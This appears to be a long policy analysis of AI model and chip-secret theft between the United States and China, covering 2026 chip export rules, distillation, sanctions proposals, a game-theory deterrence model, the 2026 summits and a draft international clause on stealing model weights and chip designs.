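Chinese companies can train models on advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

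The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which reflects both how many calculations a chip does per second and the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and its newer B200 about 36,000, so the limit comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200 chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that calculate about as fast as the H100, and that number would be almost three times the limit. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between buildings, because the rule counts data centres that share computing over a network as one.

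Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet certain conditions. The department is taking comments until 19 January and may revise the rule.

A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the rule could also push the launch of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, already behind schedule, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

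As a response to theft, however, the rule is weak because it applies to every Chinese company, whether or not the company has copied an American model. A company that stops distilling gets no more chips than one that continues, so the rule gives companies no reason to stop. It could even make distillation more attractive, because a company short of chips has more to gain from another developer's answers. But IAPS notes that large-scale distillation itself takes considerable computing power, so a chip shortage would also limit distillation.

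The same rule formally removed the American export control on model weights. The Biden administration had created this control in January 2025, as part of a worldwide licensing plan that the Trump administration declined to enforce. Removing it makes little difference to theft, because people stealing weights would not apply for an export licence. But it weakens the United States' case if it asks other countries to treat weights as especially sensitive.

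### The case for stronger penalties

Just Security argues for increasing pressure on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in three phases. In the first, the Commerce Department would add them to the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety.

In the second phase, the president would declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI. This would give the government powers stronger than an export restriction but short of a complete freeze of a company's assets. The government could bar American cloud companies from selling the three companies computing power for training, which an Entity List entry alone does not do. It could also sanction executives, engineers and the operators of false accounts. Separate lists of Chinese military companies would limit the listed companies' access to American investors and Pentagon contracts.

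If the companies still did not end their campaigns, the third phase would freeze their American assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. Foreign cloud providers would have to stop serving them or risk the same penalties. At each phase, the government would say what the companies could do to have the measures lifted, such as ending their campaigns in a way it could verify and closing their networks of false accounts.

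These conditions are the strongest part of the proposal. Unlike the November rule, they would make each penalty depend on what a company does next. But compliance would be hard to verify, because a laboratory can buy answers that other customers collected.

IAPS presumes that the distillers knew they were violating the terms of service and went ahead because the expected consequences were trivial compared with the value of what they obtained. AI providers can close accounts, but only governments can impose serious penalties. IAPS recommends that officials consider adding the distillers to the Entity List and examine whether the 2023 law on trade-secret theft applies. It also wants NIST to draw up minimum defences, mainly for smaller providers that lack security expertise.

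IAPS concedes that another model's answers do not always improve a student model and may not help with some important training methods. If so, the US government could use up diplomatic influence punishing a practice that helps China less than US officials fear.

### Retaliation, weak proof and legitimate research

American AI laboratories sell little in China, so Beijing has more effective ways to retaliate than punishing them. Just Security expects it to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States can't yet separate meaningful quantities of heavy rare earths, which are used in strong magnets, and it has little in reserve for a long cut-off. The decision to spare DeepSeek in June suggests that the risk of friction already affects American choices. China could also respond to penalties on its AI companies by giving up on any agreement about theft, but it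 has promised so little on models that this threat may not matter much.

The evidence is also a problem. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports H.R. 8283 but warns that the bill's public list would probably rest on what AI companies disclose, without independent checks. Those companies compete with the ones they accuse. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for every name, even if it keeps its sources secret. Outside readers could then catch mistakes like the impossible dates in the September advisory.

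Supporters of a tougher policy sometimes overstate the evidence. Mahmood writes that a jury convicted Ding of "collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers", but the judge found no trial evidence tying Ding's Chinese colleagues to the government. Mahmood's proposals are more cautious. They include security standards, shared warnings and a formal intelligence estimate of how much China gains from each type of theft, but no sanctions.

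Penalties could also harm legitimate research. Under the House bill's original wording, someone can count as an attacker just for breaking a provider's terms of service. Private companies write those terms and change them often, and Maldonado notes that they may forbid harmless conduct. The bill also defines an "entity of concern" as any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only one from China or Russia. A French doctoral student who trained a small model on Claude's answers could therefore meet the definition. Maldonado would limit the offence to account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and protect academic work, security testing and open-source development by law.

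This narrower definition would also be easier to defend abroad, since China has defended distillation but not the use of false accounts. Maldonado adds that the US government should explain its own practices, because the Pentagon wants models without commercial usage limits and may be tempted to use further training to get around a model's refusals. Doing this with a lawfully licensed model differs from using false accounts, but Beijing could exploit any doubt about the difference.

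Just Security justifies penalties mainly on the grounds that distilled models may reach China's military and intelligence services, but the 2015 pledge does not forbid spying for military purposes. As the United States relies more on the military threat to justify its penalties, they do less to enforce the pledge, and China can more easily describe them as part of a wider rivalry.

### How likely a thief must be to get caught

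Game theory offers a rough test of when fear of the consequences would keep two rival states from stealing from each other. Suppose each can steal from the other once a year. If both refrain, each gains R a year. If both steal, each gains a smaller amount, P, because its losses offset much of what it takes. A state that steals while the other refrains gains T in that year.

Let q be the probability that the victim detects a theft and traces it to the right state. If the victim does both, the two states steal every year from then on; otherwise, the victim continues to refrain. Let d be the value a state puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now.

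A thief gains an extra T − R in the year of the theft. If caught, it loses R − P in every later year, which is worth d·(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Stealing does not pay as long as

T − R ≤ q·d·(R − P)/(1 − d).

Take R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.8. The future loss is then 0.8 × 2 ÷ 0.2 = 8. If a theft brings in T = 5, the extra gain is 2, and a detection probability of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 is enough to prevent it. If T = 11, the extra gain is 8 and detection must be certain. If T is above 11, even certain detection will not prevent the theft.

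A single very valuable file is therefore much harder to protect by mutual restraint than a stream of ordinary secrets. A state that steals a minor chip recipe risks losing years of the other side's restraint for a small gain, but a leading model's weights could be worth more than all those years of restraint.

Sanctions can make up part of the difference. If they impose a loss F on a thief that the victim catches, the condition becomes T − R ≤ q·(8 + F). For a file worth 15 and an even chance of detection, F must be at least 16, so the loss from sanctions would have to exceed the value of the file. At a detection probability of 0.8, F need only be 7.

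The basic model assumes that nobody accuses an innocent state. Suppose instead that each year without a theft carries a 10 per cent chance that one state wrongly blames the other and restraint collapses. Restraint is then worth less, because it may end even if neither state steals. For the theft worth 5, the probability of detection needed to deter it rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Careless accusations therefore weaken deterrence, as well as harming the companies they name.

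The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. An officer who steals for private profit does not weigh the country's future losses, and a government may not be able to stop every such officer. After a discovery, the two sides would probably return to restraint at some point instead of stealing from each other forever, as the model assumes, and a thief that expected this would fear discovery less.

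The model's most important simplification is that the two states are equal. A country that is behind in AI may have more to gain from stealing than it would lose from being stolen from, so it could do as well under mutual theft as under mutual restraint. R − P would then be zero for that country, and the threat of a return to mutual theft would not deter it, however good the detection. The other state would have to rely on penalties such as cutting off access to chips, and the country would have to believe that it could keep that access by not stealing.

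## The United States and China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Neither government announced any outcome on AI that mentioned the theft of models or chip secrets. The only reported discussion of the subject was between regulators in Chengdu in July, and it stayed private until November.

### Beijing in May

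Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, three weeks after Michael Kratsios's memo on distillation. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists that memo and sanctions on Chinese oil refineries among several hostile American moves before the trip.

The White House's account of the talks, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and Iran, but not AI, chips or theft. It announces a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", which presumably exclude advanced chips. The United States also sought industrial know-how from China, which agreed to address American concerns about its restrictions on selling equipment and technology for processing rare earths.

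An essay from Fudan University (2026) credits Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, called the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain. By July, Asia Times (2026) expected AI risks and intellectual property protection to top the agenda when Xi came to Washington.

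### The exchange in Chengdu

That same month, officials from the US Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to the Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November, the Americans complained that Chinese developers were collecting the output of leading American models, and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

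Three people described the American complaint, but only one, a US official, described the Chinese reply. Neither the Commerce Department nor the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, answered Reuters' questions. The report appeared the day after Washington announced new chip restrictions, which gave an American official some reason to show that diplomacy had already failed. The account is still believable because it matches the reply China's commerce ministry gave publicly in September.

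The exchange creates a small opportunity for agreement because both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate and that some ways of doing it may be theft. They disagree about which ways are theft, and the Chinese officials did not say who would decide. The two governments could continue to agree in principle but never find that an actual case is theft.

The United States could test the offer with a specific request. It could hand over records of accounts that resellers opened with forged identity documents, and ask China's regulators to use the country's own unfair-competition law to close those businesses. China could do so without conceding that distillation is wrong or that any official had supported it. It reportedly did something similar in 2015, when it arrested a few hackers at American request before Xi's visit. The public advisory of September 2026 has made it harder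 for China to act quietly, because acting now would look like an admission.

Even a successful request would not address state spying, because an internet regulator can discipline companies but does not command the Ministry of State Security or the military. An understanding reached through the Chengdu officials might reduce the use of false accounts without reducing intrusions into AI laboratories and chip factories.

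### Washington: a dialogue and an incident channel

Before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an upbeat assessment of the preparatory talks, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). On the day of the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported the same day that Xi was urging safeguards.

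The two governments then announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with its next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from the two announcements, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council refers to "AI". The White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

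The difference has no practical effect here, but it would in a rule on theft. In 2015, the two governments recorded the same sentence. If they had used different words for "theft" or "support", each could have kept its own version of the promise.

No one has publicly explained in detail what the channel is for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the American announcement does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds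 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, which could include the theft of model weights. If a criminal group copied a model that could help people attack power grids, the government of the developer's country would have good reason to alert other countries, including China. But if China were the suspect, the warning would reveal to the thief that the theft had been detected. The channel therefore suits thefts by third parties much better than thefts by either government.

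Kratsios said after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A ban on theft would not restrict how anyone builds or uses AI, so it could be compatible with his position. But an administration this wary of international rules on AI may not want to negotiate any.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Nine days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent described his expectations for the dialogue without mentioning theft. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

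After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nonetheless treats the leaders' shared view as an agreement.

The Chinese account does not contain the phrase. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI's security risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence". Neither government appears to have published any guardrails, so the phrase is best read as Trump's description of a conversation.

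In a more definite account, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account supports the general idea of human control but does not mention military decisions. In November 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding with President Joe Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded that one.

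The November chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting, but China's account of the talks leaves out chip controls, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted.

### Trading restraint for chips

The obvious bargain is for China to stop the theft and the United States to relax its chip controls. Neither government has publicly offered this, and it would be hard to agree on for several reasons.

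First, the chips that Washington is willing to sell may not be worth much to Beijing. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while China built up its own chip industry. Washington would probably have to offer newer chips or more computing power abroad, giving up much of the advantage that the controls protect in return for a promise it could not easily check.

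The official purpose of the controls also makes it harder to trade chip access for restraint on theft. The United States says it restricts advanced chips because they could strengthen China's military and intelligence services, which they could do whether or not China steals anything. If Washington allowed sales in return for restraint on theft, it would undermine its own argument for the controls and give China more reason to call them a bargaining tool.

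China could also take back its concession more easily than the United States could. It could resume stealing at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing, but the United States could not recover chips it had already delivered. Rented computing power would be a better concession for the United States to offer. An American agency could license an overseas data centre to serve a Chinese company for six months and renew the licence only if the company and its government kept their promises. The company would then risk losing access every six months. For this purpose, Washington could adapt the licences that its November rule requires.

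China has recently kept only some of its promises, even where compliance is easy to measure. Reuters found that China was on course to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that rare-earth shipments remained far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in AsiaOne's report that Chinese officials had learned to keep their promises "step by step" instead of all at once. That leaves Beijing with concessions to withhold if Washington turns tougher. To China, the American record looks no better, since Washington announced the new chip restrictions three days before the presidents met.

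A smaller exchange would avoid most of these problems. China could shut down the resellers of false accounts, and the United States could hold off on sanctions against the companies it accuses of distillation. Either side could reverse its step within weeks, and American laboratories could check their own traffic to see whether the accounts had disappeared. The deal would not protect weights or chip recipes, but it would show whether China can act on an American complaint about AI and whether the United States responds if it does.

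### How the interests have changed since 2015

| | September 2015 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | Sanctions that Washington had threatened but not yet used | Chip controls already in force, and further penalties on hold |
| Place on the agenda | Among the main American demands before the summit | Absent from the announced outcomes |
| China's means of retaliation | Mainly the treatment of American companies in China | Also rare earths, which American industry cannot yet replace |
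| Secrets China has to protect | Few by comparison with the United States | Many, in rare earths, batteries, telecommunications and AI |
| Leading AI models | Not at issue | American ones mostly closed, Chinese ones often open |

In 2015, China could avoid a specific penalty by making a specific promise before a fixed date. The promise also required little change from China, because its commercial hacking was already falling. In 2026, a promise would not remove the chip controls, and Washington's decision in June to spare DeepSeek has made the remaining US threats less believable.

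Theft also competes with more issues for the presidents' attention. Trump wants farm sales, rare earths and the release of two detained Americans, and Xi wants concessions on Taiwan. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to begin with something easy. The presidents can leave the hardest subject for their next meeting, expected within weeks at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January.

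China now has much more to lose from theft, which is the change most favourable to a new agreement. Its restrictions on rare-earth processing technology show that it wants to keep this know-how from foreigners, and in July 2025 it also restricted exports of some technology for making battery materials. If a foreign intelligence service copied such processes for a manufacturer in its own country, it would be doing what the United States has accused China of doing since 2013. A rule against stealing trade secrets would now protect companies in both countries, so Beijing could more easily accept it as something other than an American demand.

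This argument applies less well to AI models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, so nobody needs to steal them. A ban that covered only weights would therefore mostly protect American companies, at least for now. Chinese developers do keep some models, training data and methods private, and Chinese chip designers have layouts and recipes to protect. Beijing would gain more from a rule that covered all of these than from one that covered only weights.

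Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to avoid accusations of theft, because they release their models openly and want foreign companies to build on them. According to AsiaOne, the US administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. Companies that have to disclose this may become more cautious about using a model that the developer's rivals call stolen. It is uncertain how much this matters to Beijing, because the models are free and the developers earn little from many users.

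### China's accusations against the United States

China has also begun to accuse the United States in more detail of stealing commercial secrets. On 18 December 2024 its national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, published a notice about two cyberattacks that it suspected a US intelligence agency of carrying out. According to the notice, the attackers in one case exploited a flaw in document-security software at a research institute that designs advanced materials, and used the software's update server to infect more than 270 computers. In the other, they entered the Microsoft email server of a large smart energy and digital technology company, and from there took control of more than 30 devices. CNCERT said both victims lost large amounts of trade secrets.

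CNCERT published technical reports on the two cases in January 2025, noting that the attackers had worked mainly from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. US Eastern time on weekdays, and never on major American holidays. This pattern suggests that the attackers were in the United States, but Toronto is in the same time zone, and a careful attacker can choose when to work. CNCERT did not identify the agency or name an American company that had received the files.

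In April 2025 CNCERT made a similar accusation about a Chinese supplier of commercial encryption products, saying the supplier had lost customer records and source code. An intelligence service would have its own reason to want the code, since weaknesses in it could help the service read customers' messages. That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's national time. The 2015 pledge would not cover that intrusion because the centre is a public body.

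These complaints are about as strong as many American ones. Like the security companies that investigated the Chimera intrusions, CNCERT could explain how the hackers got in but could not identify who used what they took. The United States can repeat its assurance that it does not pass secrets to its companies. The materials case is the most awkward for Washington, because both manufacturers and armed forces can use better materials.

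None of the notices concerns an AI developer. They matter to the talks mainly because China has now described itself, officially and in some detail, as a victim of trade-secret theft by a foreign state. China will find it harder to argue that a rule against such theft serves only American interests. American negotiators would have to be ready to respond to the Chinese cases if they wanted China to respond to the American ones.

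### Whether safety talks should leave theft out

Bessent treats safety and rivalry as separate subjects. He said after Shenzhen that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The argument for separating them is that an accident with either country's AI could harm the other, and that a warning is useful even from a government engaged in espionage. Adding theft to the agenda would give either side another reason to leave the talks. China suspended cooperation on cyber issues in 2014 after the United States charged five of its officers, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. If the incident channel also handled complaints about stolen models, one government might close it over an indictment shortly before it was needed. Even Just Security's plan for heavy sanctions on Chinese AI companies exempts safety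 talks.

The theft of a leading model is also a safety problem. A thief can run the model without its safeguards and before its developer has finished testing it. The risk of theft also makes caution harder to justify. A developer that holds back a model for three more months of testing loses three months of sales, while an intelligence service with a stolen copy can use it at once. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and theft would shorten that lead.

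The two parts of the September agreement may require different levels of trust. An incident channel needs little, because each side decides for itself what to report, and there is a good case for keeping accusations out of it. The dialogue on testing needs more. To compare methods for finding out whether a model can break into a power company, experts have to discuss what their models can do and where their tests fail, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know both. The more American officials suspect that their Chinese counterparts will pass on such details, the less they will say.

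The governments could at least discuss how to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, which would not require either to accuse the other. Some of the same precautions would slow a state's less determined spies. But China would have to explain how this fits with its developers' practice of publishing their best models, since anyone, including criminals, can download Kimi K3.

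## Proposals for a rule that names AI models and chip designs

No government appears to have published a draft international rule that names model weights or chip designs. The existing proposals come from think tanks and researchers. Some would apply the G20 norm to AI or have allies act without China. Others would make weights harder to steal in ways that a rival might accept.

### Applying the G20 norm to AI

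The least demanding proposal is to keep the G20 norm's text and treat it as already covering AI. The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, an article published in 2026 by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), argues that governments should respond jointly to state-sponsored economic espionage with diplomatic and economic measures, and make clear that AI creates no "grey-zone exemption" from the norm. The article proposes no declaration or wording, so the norm's reach would depend on which cases governments chose to protest.

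The existing norm is probably enough for stolen weights, because weights kept secret are trade secrets, which the norm already names. A new rule that names weights might do harm by implying that the existing norm left them out. But governments have no public case of state-backed weight theft to protest. The cases they do have involve distillation, and it is much less clear that the norm applies there. A joint protest over distillation would commit governments to a reading of "theft" that China has already rejected.

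Three ASPI analysts, Priyandita, Prakash and Hogeveen (2023), had earlier proposed something more formal in *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft*. They asked G20 leaders to reaffirm the norm and have a working group write concrete guidance on applying it and measure the scale of theft by region and industry. Without reopening the 2015 text, such guidance could settle whether an employee who copies files to a USB drive commits "theft using information and communications technology", and whether weights count as trade secrets.

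Priyandita and colleagues also show why the norm might attract support outside the United States. Southeast Asian economies made up 3.6 per cent of the targets in recorded state-sponsored cyber operations in 2014 and 15.4 per cent in 2020. The figures come from a tracker of publicly reported incidents, so better reporting may explain part of the rise. Still, governments that see their own companies as victims have a reason to care about the rule.

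ASPI first made these recommendations to the G20 in 2022, and the G20 does not seem to have acted on them. Its innovation ministers came closest at their September 2026 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Their joint statement has a chapter on intellectual property and AI, which supports trade-secret protection and "remedies against misappropriation". It does not mention theft by governments. It is mainly useful to negotiators as evidence that the members, including China, see AI as subject to ordinary trade-secret rules.

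### An agreement among allies

Allies could also make a rule without China. Kurosaki lists "alliance-level norm statements" among the ways to close the legal gap around stolen weights, but he proposes no wording. Such an agreement would have more effect than a statement only if it committed its members to share evidence, jointly name the responsible state and impose penalties prepared in advance.

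Allies already share AI models and data that they need to protect. In April 2023 Britain hosted a trial in which American, British and Australian drones worked together while their operators retrained the AI models in flight. If a rival copied the training data from a shared system like this, Kurosaki points out, Britain would have no clear legal basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty. If the three allies agreed beforehand that such theft was wrong, they might avoid the weak compromise statements that allies have sometimes issued after an attack, though their agreement would not change international law for the rival.

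The G20 offers a recent precedent. After its trade ministers met in Milwaukee in autumn 2026, fifteen participants issued their own statement on excess industrial capacity, including in older types of chips. USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026) lists the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India among them, but not China. A group formed to protect chip secrets would also need Taiwan and the Netherlands, since TSMC and NXP have both been victims. Neither government signed the Milwaukee statement in its own name.

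An agreement among victims would leave out China, the largest source of the theft, a weakness Burke noted about the 2015 pledge. Allies who agree not to steal from each other solve a much smaller problem, although the Tokyo Electron case shows that it is a real one. Their agreement would work mainly as a plan for enforcement, and its value would depend on the evidence. Members could, for example, impose penalties only when agencies in two countries had independently reached the same conclusion. That would slow them down but guard against errors like the impossible dates in the American advisory on distillation.

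### Shared security for weights

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for joint research that would not strengthen a rival, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. It suggests, among other things, common technical standards for protecting weights. Each developer would keep its own defences confidential. The joint work would cover encryption for very large weight files, connections for tamper-resistant hardware, and ways for an outsider to check a developer's security without seeing the weights.

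The paper's best precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States gained from this because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rival countries today would similarly benefit if criminals could not steal a model that helps people attack power grids.

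The comparison is imperfect because a permissive action link did not stop either country from spying on the other, whereas better protection for weights would keep out spies as well as criminals. An American official might reasonably ask why the United States should help China hide its best unreleased models. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that the work must not reveal weaknesses in systems already in use. Still, shared standards require no promise and no trust in the other side's restraint, so they would be useful even if both governments kept trying to steal.

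Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them inside. Users would send questions and receive answers through an interface too limited to carry the weights. The device would have no operating system for an intruder to take over. It could also restrict how much each answer reveals, which would hinder distillation. Nobody has built one, and it would need the equivalent of a full AI processor, whereas existing security modules hold fairly simple chips for encryption. The proposed processor would also run only finished models, so the weights would still be exposed during training.

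Gekker and colleagues suggest that the modules could support verification between countries, because they would let a developer prove where its weights are and who can use them. This would be of limited help with a ban on theft, because the proof covers only the owner's copy, and a spy service that had stolen the weights would run them on ordinary chips. The modules could still help to identify a theft. If every legitimate copy of a model were in a sealed device, a copy found anywhere else would have to be stolen.

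Other methods could help an accused company clear itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "proof of learning", a record showing that a particular training process produced a particular model. A Chinese developer accused of using stolen weights could present such a record in its defense. A related design would add a tamper-proof processor to AI chips to log the training data, which might eventually help in disputes over distillation. According to the paper, both still need research and development.

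### What China has asked for

China does not appear to have proposed a rule against stealing AI models. Its closest official statement came at the Chapel Hill meeting, where Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, said that China wanted to protect intellectual property while promoting the sharing of AI research and technical experience. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), Jiang also called open source part of AI's nature and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for setting standards. These remarks suggest that Beijing might ask for easier access to foreign AI in return for a promise on theft.

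An older Chinese formula is more useful to a drafter. Kurosaki quotes Xi as saying that no state should "engage in, connive at or support" cyber activities that undermine another country's national security. "Connive at" goes further than the 2015 pledge, since a government that knows about a theft and ignores it could be said to connive at it. The formula also has no commercial-intent clause. If the United States declares its companies' weights a national security asset, a Chinese theft of them for military use arguably breaks Xi's rule. On the same reading, much of what the NSA does in China would also break it, which is presumably why American negotiators have not adopted the phrase.

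### A draft clause and six cases

To see what naming AI models and chip designs would change, suppose that governments adopted this rule:

> No state should take, or knowingly support the taking of, unpublished AI model weights or confidential chip designs and manufacturing processes from a foreign company without its consent, by any method or for any purpose.

The clause is an invented example. Unlike the G20 norm, it names what is protected, covers methods other than hacking, and does not require commercial intent. It still requires that a state be involved.

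| Situation | G20 norm | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| A state hacks an AI developer and gives the weights to a national company | Breach | Breach |
| A state hacks an AI developer and gives the weights to its military | No breach | Breach |
| A state-funded company recruits an insider, who brings a chip recipe | No breach unless officials supported it, and doubtful even then | No breach unless officials knowingly supported it |
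| A company distils a foreign model, and its government is aware of this | Probably no breach | No breach |
| An employee takes process secrets for a supplier based in a friendly state | No breach | No breach |
| A state spies on a rival's AI project to learn whether it is dangerous | No breach | Breach only if it takes the weights or chip secrets |

The first case is easy under either text, and naming the weights adds only emphasis.

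The draft makes the clearest difference in the military case, because it deletes the words about commercial advantage. A victim would no longer have to prove why the thief wanted the file, or worry that an army might share it with a company a year later. The same deletion would make major powers reluctant to sign. The United States would give up little by promising not to steal Chinese weights, since Chinese developers publish many of their best models. It would give up more by promising not to steal chip designs, since an intelligence service might want the designs of a Huawei processor to find flaws in Chinese military equipment.

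Under the draft, it would no longer matter whether the recruited engineer used a computer or a notebook. The link to the government would still be a problem, as it was with Jinhua and CXMT. The drafters could treat every state-funded company as part of the state, but governments in many countries subsidise chip makers or own shares in them, and few would accept responsibility for everything those companies do.

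The draft does not cover distillation, for two reasons. A company that distills a model takes its answers, not its weights, and a government that merely knows about this has not supported it. Adding the word "distillation" would solve only the first problem and would also forbid some legitimate research. A narrower addition might cover the use of false identities to extract a model's hidden reasoning, a practice Chinese officials have not defended. Adding Xi's phrase "connive at" could solve the second problem, if both governments were willing to be judged by it.

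The friendly supplier resembles Tokyo Electron's unit in Taiwan, and no rule about state conduct could cover it. The real case also shows that the draft is wrong to specify a "foreign" company, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and could argue that TSMC is not foreign. The G20 norm avoids this problem because it does not mention the victim's nationality. A better draft would protect any company outside the territory that a government actually administers.

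The last case depends on what the spies take. They could read a laboratory's emails or safety tests without breaching the draft, but they could not copy the model to test it themselves, even though that might be the only reliable way to find out what it can do.

Of the six situations, the draft changes only the military theft from permitted to forbidden, though it partly affects the insider and safety check cases. A second sentence would achieve more if it required a state that receives credible evidence of stolen weights or chip secrets on its territory to investigate and to stop companies from using them. A government could comply without admitting any part in the theft. This duty would require governments to do far more than restraint does, but compliance would be easier to check because the accuser could see whether an investigation had taken place.

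If a rule lists what it protects, a thief could point to whatever the list omits. The draft leaves out training methods, which can be worth as much as weights. It also leaves out sabotage. Kurosaki cites research showing that for as little as $60, an attacker could have corrupted parts of the datasets used to train major AI models. The clause would not cover an intruder who did this inside a laboratory, because the intruder would take nothing.

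### Spying on dangerous projects

Some strategists think rivals need to be able to spy on each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects that if a state came close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would fear permanent domination and threaten to sabotage the project. That threat would discourage every state from racing ahead. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence depends on rivals knowing roughly how far each project has got. If a ban on spying hid the projects, a government might assume the worst and attack a harmless one.

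This is a good argument against a ban on all unauthorised access, which the African Union's position implies, but a weaker one against a ban on taking weights. A government can judge whether a project is close to a breakthrough from its electricity use, chip purchases, staff and test results. Copying the model goes further, because it gives the government the capability that everyone feared. A rival could steal the finished system instead of sabotaging it, and the supposed balance would collapse. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends that developers guard weights closely against terrorists and other rogue groups.

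Verification raises a similar difficulty. If the United States and China agreed to limit some dangerous kind of AI, each would want to check that the other complied, and would have to rely on intelligence for much of this until technical methods were ready. The 1972 arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union offer a precedent for protecting such intelligence, since they forbade each side to interfere with the satellites and other means the other used for verification.

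The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, went further. It let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other, with cameras of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. An AI version might let foreign experts watch a developer test its own model without taking a copy. The developer could cheat by presenting a weaker model, but a secure weight module might help by proving which weights it was running. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre may also learn about its security systems. A government worried about theft may therefore object to inspections.

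### Defences, promises and the leader's advantage

A sceptic will say that a laboratory should spend its effort on locks and leave promises to the diplomats. The two can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose that foreign services make six attempts a year to copy a laboratory's weights, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of success. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

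1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

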